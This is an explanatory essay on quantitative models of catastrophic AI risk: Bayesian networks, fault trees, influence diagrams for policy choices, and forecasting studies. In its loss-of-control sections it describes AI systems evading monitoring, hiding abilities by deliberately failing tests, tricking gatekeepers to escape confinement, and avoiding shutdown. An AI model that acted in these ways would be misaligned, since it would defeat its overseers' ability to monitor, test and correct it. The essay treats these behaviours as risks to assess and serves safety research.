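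The 90% and 20% pass rates are the hardest numbers to obtain, and the paper acknowledges that there is no standard method for converting test results into probabilities. It suggests giving a network only earlier data and checking whether it would have predicted later incidents. Even an accurate network could not determine how much risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society.

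### Questions from an expert workshop

The 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, a group that includes members of both projects, compares the two approaches and draws on a discussion among 22 experts. SaferAI's scenarios describe particular attacks in more operational detail and express the result as damage. The threshold network represents the wider system, including defences, and is designed to show whether risk has crossed a threshold.

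Researchers have not agreed on which kind of graph suits which risk, and results from different kinds are hard to compare. Several participants doubted that more detail would help while data are so scarce. According to the paper, researchers will probably need several models, and two models can give different estimates of the damage yet rank safeguards in the same order.

Incomplete coverage also makes thresholds harder to apply. A set of scenarios that leaves out some routes to harm gives only a lower bound on the total. If that bound exceeds a regulator's limit, the regulator has reason to act, but an estimate below the limit shows little, because the missing routes could bring the true total above it.

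Experts who can estimate the probabilities in these networks are scarce, because few people understand both AI and a specialist field such as cybersecurity. Nobody yet knows whether superforecasters can judge technical steps well enough to replace these experts. Language models could also give estimates, but this would be partly circular, because they would be assessing systems much like themselves.

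**Validation.** Researchers can check individual steps of a risk model, even though they can't compare predicted catastrophes with past ones. For example, they could give some novices access to an AI, measure how much more often they complete a task than novices without access, and compare the result with the model's estimate before adding the result as an input. Participants also wanted modellers to record the assumptions behind each number and to update the model when a much stronger AI or a new kind of attack appears, as well as on a fixed schedule.

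### What carries over to loss of control

According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI intended its approach to cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks. But in the later online discussion, the SaferAI researcher said the team was taking "a very different approach" to loss of control, a more qualitative one.

Some of the method would still transfer to modelling loss of control. Modellers could divide it into stages: an AI tries to get around its restrictions, monitoring misses the attempt, the AI secures a way to keep running, and people fail to shut it down. They could also keep each expert's answers together when sampling. Developers can test whether monitoring catches an AI that tries to evade it, and record real attempts.

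SaferAI measures how much AI multiplies existing damage. This method doesn't work for the risk of losing control of AI, because that risk is zero without AI, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Murray and colleagues had the same problem with types of cyberattack that nobody has yet attempted. Using today's AI systems as the baseline doesn't solve the problem, because a few years without an AI takeover are much weaker evidence than decades without a nuclear war.

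Choosing scenarios would be harder too. The workshop paper notes that loss of control has no historical analogues and no shared list of stages like MITRE ATT&CK. Separate teams would probably divide the process into different stages, so their estimates would be hard to compare.

Test results are also harder to interpret in a model of loss of control. The cyberattack models assume that someone wants to attack, so they only have to estimate how much AI helps. A model of loss of control must also estimate the probability that the AI would try to take control, and an AI that would try has a reason to hide its abilities. In the phishing example, failing the test would lower the probability of expert-level ability from 40% to 8%. If an AI with that ability deliberately failed half of the tests it would otherwise pass, a failure would lower the probability only to 31%.

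Tests are most informative about the early stages, before an AI has gained much power. Developers cannot safely test whether AI systems that had already caused great damage could go on to disempower humanity, a later stage about which Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed sharply.

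## Research and policy choices as decision nodes

Governments and research funders have to act on loss of control over AI before anyone can test its later stages. To compare their options with an influence diagram, an analyst sets the decision node to each option in turn, calculates the probability of each outcome and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

### A research programme in the 2022 network

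Pilditch's network has no decision nodes, but it is easy to add one. For example, the decision could be whether a funder pays for research into tools for inspecting AI systems. An arrow from this decision to the opacity node replaces the node's single probability of 50% with a two-row table that gives 50% without the research and 25% with it. The 25% is invented, and every other number stays the same.

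The earlier calculation gives a 3.988% chance that people can build an AGI with the means, motive and opportunity to cause a catastrophe. In that case, the chance that someone builds it and it causes a catastrophe is 73.2% if its dangers are opaque and 5.85% if they are not.

- Without the programme: 0.03988 × (0.50 × 0.732 + 0.50 × 0.0585) = 1.58%
- With the programme: 0.03988 × (0.25 × 0.732 + 0.75 × 0.0585) = 0.90%

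To turn this into a decision, the funder needs a value node. Suppose a future without a catastrophe is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the programme costs 0.2 on the same scale.

As a side effect, the programme might make a susceptible system more likely, because people who can inspect an AGI may trust it more and connect it to more power stations and logistics hubs. A second arrow, from the decision to the susceptible-system node, represents this effect. In the last row of the table, the probability of a susceptible system is assumed to rise from 20% to 35%.

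| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Expected value after cost |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 1.58% | 98.42 |
| Programme | 0.90% | 98.90 |
| Programme with the side effect | 1.58% | 98.22 |

The programme is worth funding at any cost below 0.67 if it has no side effect. The side effect raises susceptibility enough to cancel the whole reduction in risk. Because the programme also has a cost, not funding it becomes the better choice before that point, when susceptibility reaches about 30%.

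Analysts also have to evaluate programmes together. Halving opacity alone reduces the risk by 0.67 percentage points, and halving susceptibility alone reduces it by 0.79. Halving both reduces it by 1.12 points, less than the sum of 1.46, because each programme leaves less risk for the other to remove.

### ASI-PATH's five interventions

Barrett and Baum attached five decision nodes to their fault tree, without numbers.

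| Intervention | Events it acts on | How it might fail or backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards for risky research | Each route to a seed AI; the creation of a superintelligence without containment | Boards may misjudge projects, or miss foreign and secret ones |
| Encouraging safety research | All thirty ways of failing to make an AI's goals safe | It may be unclear which research reduces the risk |
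| Enhancing human abilities, for example with brain-computer interfaces | The three kinds of soft takeoff | The technology may come too late, or enhanced people may build an unsafe AI |
| Confinement, such as an AI that can only answer questions | A superintelligence's escape from containment | The AI may trick its gatekeepers or find a way out that nobody foresaw |
| Enforcement by other AIs | A superintelligence's escape from containment | The enforcing AIs must be both willing and able to stop the others |

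Each intervention has a separate arrow to every basic event it acts on, because its effect may differ from one event to another. A review board might easily stop a project that copies parts of the human brain, since such a project could need a large dedicated team, but it might do little about an AI that emerges from the internet. Encouraging safety research might persuade developers to attempt a proof of safety before launch. It would help less with a flawed theory during takeoff, when there might be no time to develop a better one.

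Barrett and Baum included only some of the possible arrows, as illustrations, and some of the missing ones represent harms. Barrett and Baum warn that enhanced people might create an unsafe superintelligence, but no arrow leads from human enhancement to the creation of a seed AI. They also list interference by another AI as a way safe goals can fail, so enforcement needs an arrow to that branch. Confinement needs one too, because it can hinder the teaching of human values. Adding numbers to only the existing arrows would make all three interventions look better than Barrett and Baum's discussion suggests.

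Five yes-or-no interventions give 32 possible combinations. Confinement and enforcement act on the same event, so the benefit of each depends heavily on whether the other is in place.

### Research agendas in the MTAIR map

The MTAIR team intended the map in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* to support decisions as well as discussion. One module covers how safety research affects the rest of the map. Humanity can avoid misaligned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in this module by never building HLMI, by correcting problems as they appear, or by working out in advance how to align it. The team had not yet modelled the first route, and research agendas mostly belong to the third.

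The most detailed part concerns *iterated distillation and amplification*, a proposal to train an AI to imitate a person working with several AI assistants, then use the improved AI as the assistants in the next round. In the model, this agenda succeeds only if three conditions hold:

1. The research produces a usable method before HLMI arrives.
2. The resulting AI can compete with less safe designs on training cost, running cost and ability.
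3. Any AI that does perfectly on the training objective has safe intentions.

The first condition is that the research is ready before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives. When it is ready depends on investment and luck, and an early alarm about HLMI can speed it up. A funder's decision node would connect to investment.

Suppose, for example, that HLMI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2028 to 2037, and that extra money would make the method ready at the end of 2032 instead of the end of 2035. The chance that the method is ready before HLMI arrives would rise from 20% to 50%. If the other two conditions each have an independent 50% chance of holding, the agenda's chance of success would rise by only 7.5 percentage points, from 5% to 12.5%. Catastrophic risk would fall by even less if another agenda might have succeeded anyway.

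The team did not get as far as estimating numbers like these. They were unsure how long each agenda would take, how to count partial success and how much one agenda would help another. They modelled a second agenda, on the mathematical foundations of reliable agents, more simply, partly because researchers disputed its value and could not agree on what the dispute was about. Research into how AI systems work was hard to fit into the map, which gave each agenda its own path, because this research supports several other agendas. The team therefore put some of the research's effects in the module on learned goals, where better tools can detect deception or help developers train systems that don't deceive.

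The team called this module much more of a work in progress than the rest of the map. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* describes the module's purpose as understanding "whether and how research could be useful", which has to come before comparing research agendas by their benefits and costs.

### Forecasts from a policy workshop

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute asked forecasters directly about policies at a two-day workshop. The institute had just organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the results.

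The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how fast AI improved, how many groups led the field, and whether companies and countries cooperated. Experts then named the developments most likely to lead to each scenario. The organizers picked about 20 of these developments, matched them to possible actions by the US government or leading companies, and wrote forecasting questions. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered a typical question. Metaculus reported the median answers and warned that they had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information could easily change them.

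The participants were most optimistic about export controls on AI models and about restricting APIs, the interfaces through which outside programs use a company's model, to block requests that might start recursive self-improvement. Aldred adds that export controls could hamper open-source efforts to build and spread powerful AI. Whether that is good or bad depends on the values in the value node.

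For policies on computer hardware, participants forecast whether more than ten groups would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. They gave probabilities of 51% and 68%, presumably with and without the policies. Using these forecasts in a decision also requires an estimate of how the number of groups affects the risk. If the risk of catastrophe were 10% with more than ten groups and 8% with ten or fewer, lowering the probability of more than ten groups from 68% to 51% would reduce the risk by only about a third of a percentage point, from 9.4% to 9.0%.

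### Why a conditional forecast is not a policy's effect

One of the workshop's scenarios ends in a long pause in AI development. In the participants' story, terrorists use an advanced language model to blackmail politicians in five countries, several victims kill themselves, and the news coverage pushes governments towards a pause. A forecaster estimating the risk "given a pause" should therefore think partly of worlds in which AI has already proved dangerous.

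An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. In it, AI has a 30% chance of proving visibly dangerous. Governments adopt a pause 80% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A pause halves the risk of catastrophe in both cases, from 20% to 10% if AI proves visibly dangerous and from 2% to 1% if it doesn't.

| | Pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk given that governments chose this | 8.0% | 3.6% |
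| Risk if someone imposes this in every case | 3.7% | 7.4% |

The first row compares conditional probabilities, which make a pause look more than twice as dangerous as no pause. About 77% of pauses happen in the dangerous case, so a pause is evidence that AI is dangerous. The second row gives the effect of the policy. To calculate it, the analyst deletes the arrow from visible danger to the pause, as with the chip restrictions in the MTAIR map, and leaves the chance of danger at 30%. Jackson and colleagues credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with *do-calculus*, the general method for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions.

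The error can also make a policy look better than it is. In the workshop's story, only three groups of companies and the US government can build the most advanced models, which makes an agreement easier to reach. If having few developers also makes AI safer, forecasters who condition on a pause will credit the pause with safety that would have existed without it.

Organizers can reduce the problem by asking for the risk with and without a pause, first assuming that AI has proved dangerous and then assuming that it hasn't. In the example, forecasters would answer 10% and 20%, then 1% and 2%. Weighting the first pair by 30% and the second by 70% gives the second row of the table. But this works only if the questions cover every important common cause of the policy and the catastrophe.

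The issue affects current work, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists conditional policy forecasts as a way to identify promising policies. Meyer's certification example in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* avoids this particular mistake by having the law lower the probability that developers deploy a misaligned system, instead of treating the law as an observation about the world.

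### A waiting period between models

One proposal under discussion in late 2026 is a waiting period between generations of AI models. A company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps for three months, before using it to help build the next one.

Such a rule would affect several nodes in the existing models. It would give researchers time to inspect the new AI model, which should reduce opacity in Pilditch's network. In the MTAIR map, it would delay HLMI and so help safety research succeed before HLMI arrives. In ASI-PATH, it would make takeoff softer, with more chances to train and contain each generation.

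Delay could also make takeoff harder to control. Barrett and Baum point out that a seed AI created earlier might improve more slowly, because its hardware and programming tools would be worse. If chips kept improving during each wait, later generations might advance faster once the wait ended.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives one of the few estimates of how much delaying superintelligence would reduce existential risk. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to bring this close to zero. Each year of delay would then reduce the risk by about one percentage point, and a three-month delay by about a quarter of a point.

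McAleese weighs this against the other disasters that a safe superintelligence could have prevented. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes add a risk of only about one in a million per year. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies could add far more, and if all these risks together exceeded one percentage point a year, delay would increase the total risk. The one-point figure also assumes steady progress by human researchers, so it is a poor guide to three months in which AI agents do much of the safety research, or in which a company also keeps its strongest model out of that research.

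Nobody has estimated how much three months of inspection would reduce opacity, or how often it would reveal a serious flaw. If a company can prepare its next training run during the wait, the real delay may be much shorter than three months. The diagram also needs a second decision node for what the company does after the wait, with an arrow leading to it from the inspection results. If no result would stop the company from using the model, the inspection has no value as information for that decision.

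### Rivals who respond

The largest gap concerns companies that don't wait. In another example with invented numbers, the next generation of AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe if the leading company builds it without waiting, 0.6% if the leader waits, and 2% if a less careful rival builds it first. If nobody waits, the rival has a 10% chance of building it first, and the total risk is 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 2% = 1.1%. If only the leader waits, the total risk falls as long as the rival's chance of building it first stays below about 36%, and rises if that chance is higher.

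If the rule bound both companies, left the rival's chance at 10% and cut the rival's risk to 1.2%, the total risk would be 0.66%. A single node labelled "waiting period" would omit whom the rule covers and whether they comply, so the model must specify both.

A standard influence diagram has one decision-maker. An analyst can represent a rival as an uncertain node whose probabilities depend on the leader's choice, but the rival also makes choices and may base them on a guess about what the leader will do next. Diagrams with several decision-makers can represent these choices if the analyst knows what each decision-maker wants. The workshop's story about a pause required a judgement about what China wants. In it, China at first resists a treaty limiting large training runs, then joins because its access to AI chips depends on joining.

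The network in Pilditch's *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* treats rivalry more simply. Competition is one reason people might build an AGI even with no incentive to do so, and the probability of this stays at 50% whatever anyone else does. The network therefore can't show a rival speeding up because a careful developer has stopped.

### Missing values and costs

Jackson and colleagues observe that most analyses of catastrophic AI risk are qualitative, which makes them hard to use for setting priorities or comparing policies. Even models with probabilities rarely include values or costs, partly because the values are morally contested. Barrett and Baum, for example, left open whether a superintelligence might matter morally in its own right. They added that a good outcome could be as important as a catastrophe, partly because a safe superintelligence could help prevent other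 disasters.

The exact value placed on avoiding a catastrophe hardly matters when a research programme is cheap. Someone who valued it at only $100 trillion, roughly one year of world output, should pay up to $670 billion for the 0.67-percentage-point reduction in the first example. Costs still matter to a funder with a limited budget. A programme that cuts the risk by 0.2 points for $1 billion is a better first purchase than one that cuts it by 0.67 points for $10 billion, however bad a catastrophe would be.

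Whether a policy that delays or prevents AGI is worthwhile can depend on the values assigned to the outcomes. In Pilditch's network, a completely effective ban until 2070 would remove a 1.58% risk of catastrophe, but also a 30.6% chance of AGI without catastrophe by then. If a catastrophe would destroy all the value of a future without AGI, the ban is worthwhile only if an AGI that causes no catastrophe would, on average, add less than about 5% to that value. Two people who accept every probability in the network could still disagree about the ban because one expects such an AGI to improve the future by 2% and the other by 20%.

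## Whether the value lies in the estimate or in locating disagreement

The policy comparisons in the previous section all depend on a probability of catastrophe, and people disagree about whether estimating one is the right use for these models. The Future Fund wanted a number to guide its grants, and Jackson and colleagues want one that can trigger a safety threshold. The MTAIR team thought its map might be more valuable than any numbers, and some critics oppose any use of the numbers in government.

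### A probability that sets a budget

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculated what share of national income a country should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, counting only people already alive. A simple version of the formula is:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here, *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its income.

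In Jones's fuller model, each extra dollar achieves less than the last. The central case assumes a 1% risk over the next decade, and that spending could remove at most half of it. It also assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and solving the equation for lower risks gives a budget of zero below about 0.24%.

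In a 2023 study discussed below, a group of sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and worried experts put it at 20%. Jones's equation gives a best budget of zero for the first figure and about 46% of GDP for the second. The comparison is only illustrative, since Jones's risk covers ten years, but it shows how much the budget can depend on the risk estimate. The budget depends just as much on how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured. Even at a risk of 1%, the best budget is zero if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk.

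In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general, without appeal to the interests of distant future generations.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government must be able to justify restrictions to the people affected, and that nobody can justify a probability of AI extinction well enough for that. Insurers can count past accidents by similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligence. Physicists can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid strike from the frequency of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely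 on their own judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can measure skill at predicting rare events, so a good track record may not be a reason to trust one forecaster's estimate of such an event over another's. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. The 1% floor affects only the rarest 1% of events, and even there it worsens the forecaster's log score only slightly. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show from log scores that the first forecaster is better.

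That number depends heavily on the set-up, in which the two people forecast different events with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they instead forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, the exact forecaster would gain 0.0025 points per event on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the lead would become clear after roughly (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100 events. So skill with rare events is measurable in principle. The more serious problem is the lack of cases similar to AI extinction, which means that even a good record on a thousand rare events in finance or politics would be weak evidence of skill at predicting it.

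Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The log score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to give a higher probability.

One reader replied that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about something unprecedented. Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* argues more generally that not knowing how dangerous AI is does not make it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a political principle that no forecast can establish or refute.

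They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. A government could apply a looser version of this test by asking how high the risk would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost. If that threshold is 0.01%, the sceptics and the worried experts should both support the policy. If it is 0.24%, as in Jones's central case, the sceptics put the risk below the threshold and the worried experts put it above, so the government needs an estimate of the risk to decide.

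Another reader pointed out that AI has no clear baseline comparable to the world climate researchers can describe, in which nobody tries to cut emissions, because AI companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them. This problem also affects Jones's model, which starts from the risk with no spending on safety.

### Cowen's demand for a model

Cowen argued on the EconTalk podcast that people worried about AI needed to make a more convincing case (*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, 2023). According to excerpts in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, he had asked well-informed people for a model of how the world is supposed to end and concluded that nobody had built one. He contrasted this with COVID-19 and climate change, where anyone can look at the models and researchers test them against data.

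If probability models count, Cowen was wrong that nobody had modeled existential risk from AI, since Baum and colleagues published a model in 2017 and Carlsmith published another in 2021. But nobody had tested either model against data, and the lack of testing was the more important part of his complaint.

The defender of *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* who wanted technical models only for technical questions added that Cowen's own example, COVID-19, involved both equations for how the disease spread and behavioural science for predicting how the public would respond. The defender said that much of that behavioural science turned out to be wrong.

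Others tried to build the kind of model Cowen wanted. One person built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. That person says Cowen agreed that it was "cool, but not actual evidence". *a basic economics style model of ai existential risk*, a later attempt, describes an initial worry that a model has enough free choices to produce any answer. Jones's model takes the form an economist would expect, in which a person divides income between consumption and safety, but the probability of extinction is one of its inputs.

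Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, help explain why a better model is hard to build. They examine the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, without taking a side on whether it is true. The argument for it is that people can't specify their values perfectly, that an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to take the world apart for resources, that people can't survive this, and that a powerful enough AI would get around any restriction. A model can test this argument only if it represents what the argument relies on, just as a model in which the Moon stands still can't test whether a rocket will miss because the Moon moves. Kovarik and colleagues derive five conditions:

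1. The modeller has at least tried to represent reality accurately.
2. Things people care about, such as happiness or harm, are not basic elements of the model, because the argument depends on how hard they are to define.
3. The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
4. Some outcomes represent human extinction.
5. The model includes at least one feature that could let an AI get around restrictions: other agents it can influence, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, or possibilities its designer did not foresee.

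The simple graphs in this field fail the second and third conditions. In Pilditch's network, "misaligned goal" is a yes-or-no node, and the table for the outcome just gives the probability that a powerful, misaligned AGI causes a catastrophe. The network therefore records how convincing someone finds the argument, and can't be used to test it. Kovarik and colleagues give an extreme example of the same fault, a model in which the AI's two possible actions are called "help" and "harm".

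Meeting all five conditions would probably make a model too complex for rigorous proof, and experiments might require building the dangerous AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk could be real but undetectable by current scientific methods. The one option they leave open is to divide the question into sub-problems and study each with a simpler model. A Bayesian network would be a natural way to combine the results, so the conditions still allow using one to organize evidence from elsewhere, though they count against treating it as evidence for its own inputs.

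### A negotiation over oil platforms

For decades, oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies could not agree on how to decommission the oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a project called Rigs-to-Reefs ended the deadlock by introducing a model, which focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options. Eventually, 20 of the 22 organizations involved supported the same plan, and the California legislature passed it into law almost unanimously.

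This is a single case, reported by people who recommend the method, and no one can know what would have happened without the model. The organizations also had an easier task than the two sides in the AI debate. They had to agree on a plan for structures that already existed, and they could support it for different reasons without agreeing on a forecast. The example is better evidence that a model can help people compare options than that it can bring their probability estimates closer together.

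### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute study that tested whether people who disagreed strongly about AI could find their cruxes, and whether this would reduce their disagreement. The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism community and the study's funder, Open Philanthropy. Participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

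| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
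| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The medians for an event that kills more than 60% of people within five years were also far apart, at 1% and 32%, so the gap was not just a result of the strict definition.

Persuasion accounted for little of the narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

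The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory. Several more years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. But for a typical pair of participants, the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about 5%.

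Even a question that matters greatly to both sides may not bring them closer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one side puts the risk at 20% and the other at 1%, and both give a certain test result a 50% chance. Getting that result would move them to 30% and 1.9%, and not getting it would move them to 10% and 0.1%. The gap would become 28.1 or 9.9 points, which averages 19, the same as before. Unless an answer could reverse which side gives the higher estimate, the question can narrow the gap on average only if the two sides disagree about how likely each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI and still disagreed about extinction, so a 2030 question may have had little to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the related point that if one question could settle most of a dispute, the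 two sides would probably disagree less already.

The remaining differences were broader. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group was more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments.

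That last difference may come partly from their positions. One reader suggested that predicting a break with history requires a longer argument than predicting that history will continue. Another replied that this requirement doesn't make long arguments more reliable.

By the end of the study, the two groups could mostly summarize each other's arguments well. This supports the claim that people can locate their disagreements, but not the hope that locating them leads to agreement. The study also tests the models only indirectly, because the participants did not build a shared graph. A shared graph might have helped in at least one place. The concerned group began its summary of its own view by saying that survival requires many things to go right, and a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of that view left this out. If the two groups had drawn a fault tree together, they would have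 had to choose between an AND gate and an OR gate at this point.

### Which side has predicted AI better?

Some of the questions from the 2022 tournament now have answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts turn out to have underestimated AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
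|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less.

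This is evidence against the sceptics' assumption of slow change, at least for AI. But across all 38 resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple extrapolation of past trends. Expecting faster technological change made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk.

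Superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap. In its May and June 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts (70% against 62%) that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

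The same survey suggests that the speed of progress matters more than it seemed in 2023, when most questions about AI capabilities were weak cruxes. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. "Rapid" means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, which is a far bigger change than a higher benchmark score.

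Someone who has forecast AI capabilities well may not forecast the later steps of these models well. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Accurate predictions of benchmark scores are therefore a reason to trust a forecaster on whether APS systems are feasible, but a much weaker reason to trust them on Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, which depend on how governments and companies respond.

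### Checking consistency, directing research and communicating

The best-supported use of these models is checking consistency, because arithmetic alone can show that two answers conflict, as it often did in the conditional-trees study. But consistency does not show which camp is right, since estimates of 0.12% and 20% can each be internally consistent.

AI systems may soon make these checks easier. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that these systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but it lists conditional forecasts, which supply most of a Bayesian network's numbers, among the remaining challenges.

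The best precedent for using these models to direct research is nuclear safety, where regulators used fault trees to set priorities even after they stopped trusting the overall risk estimate. In AI, the conditional trees identified questions that would change people's forecasts. The 2023 collaboration found that tests for dangerous capabilities mattered to both camps, so both have a reason to fund them even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 150. No study seems to have examined whether funders who use such models choose better projects than funders who don't.

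The evidence on communicating risk estimates is mostly anecdotal, but it suggests that single numbers communicate risk poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. A sceptic in the 2023 study, by contrast, thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.
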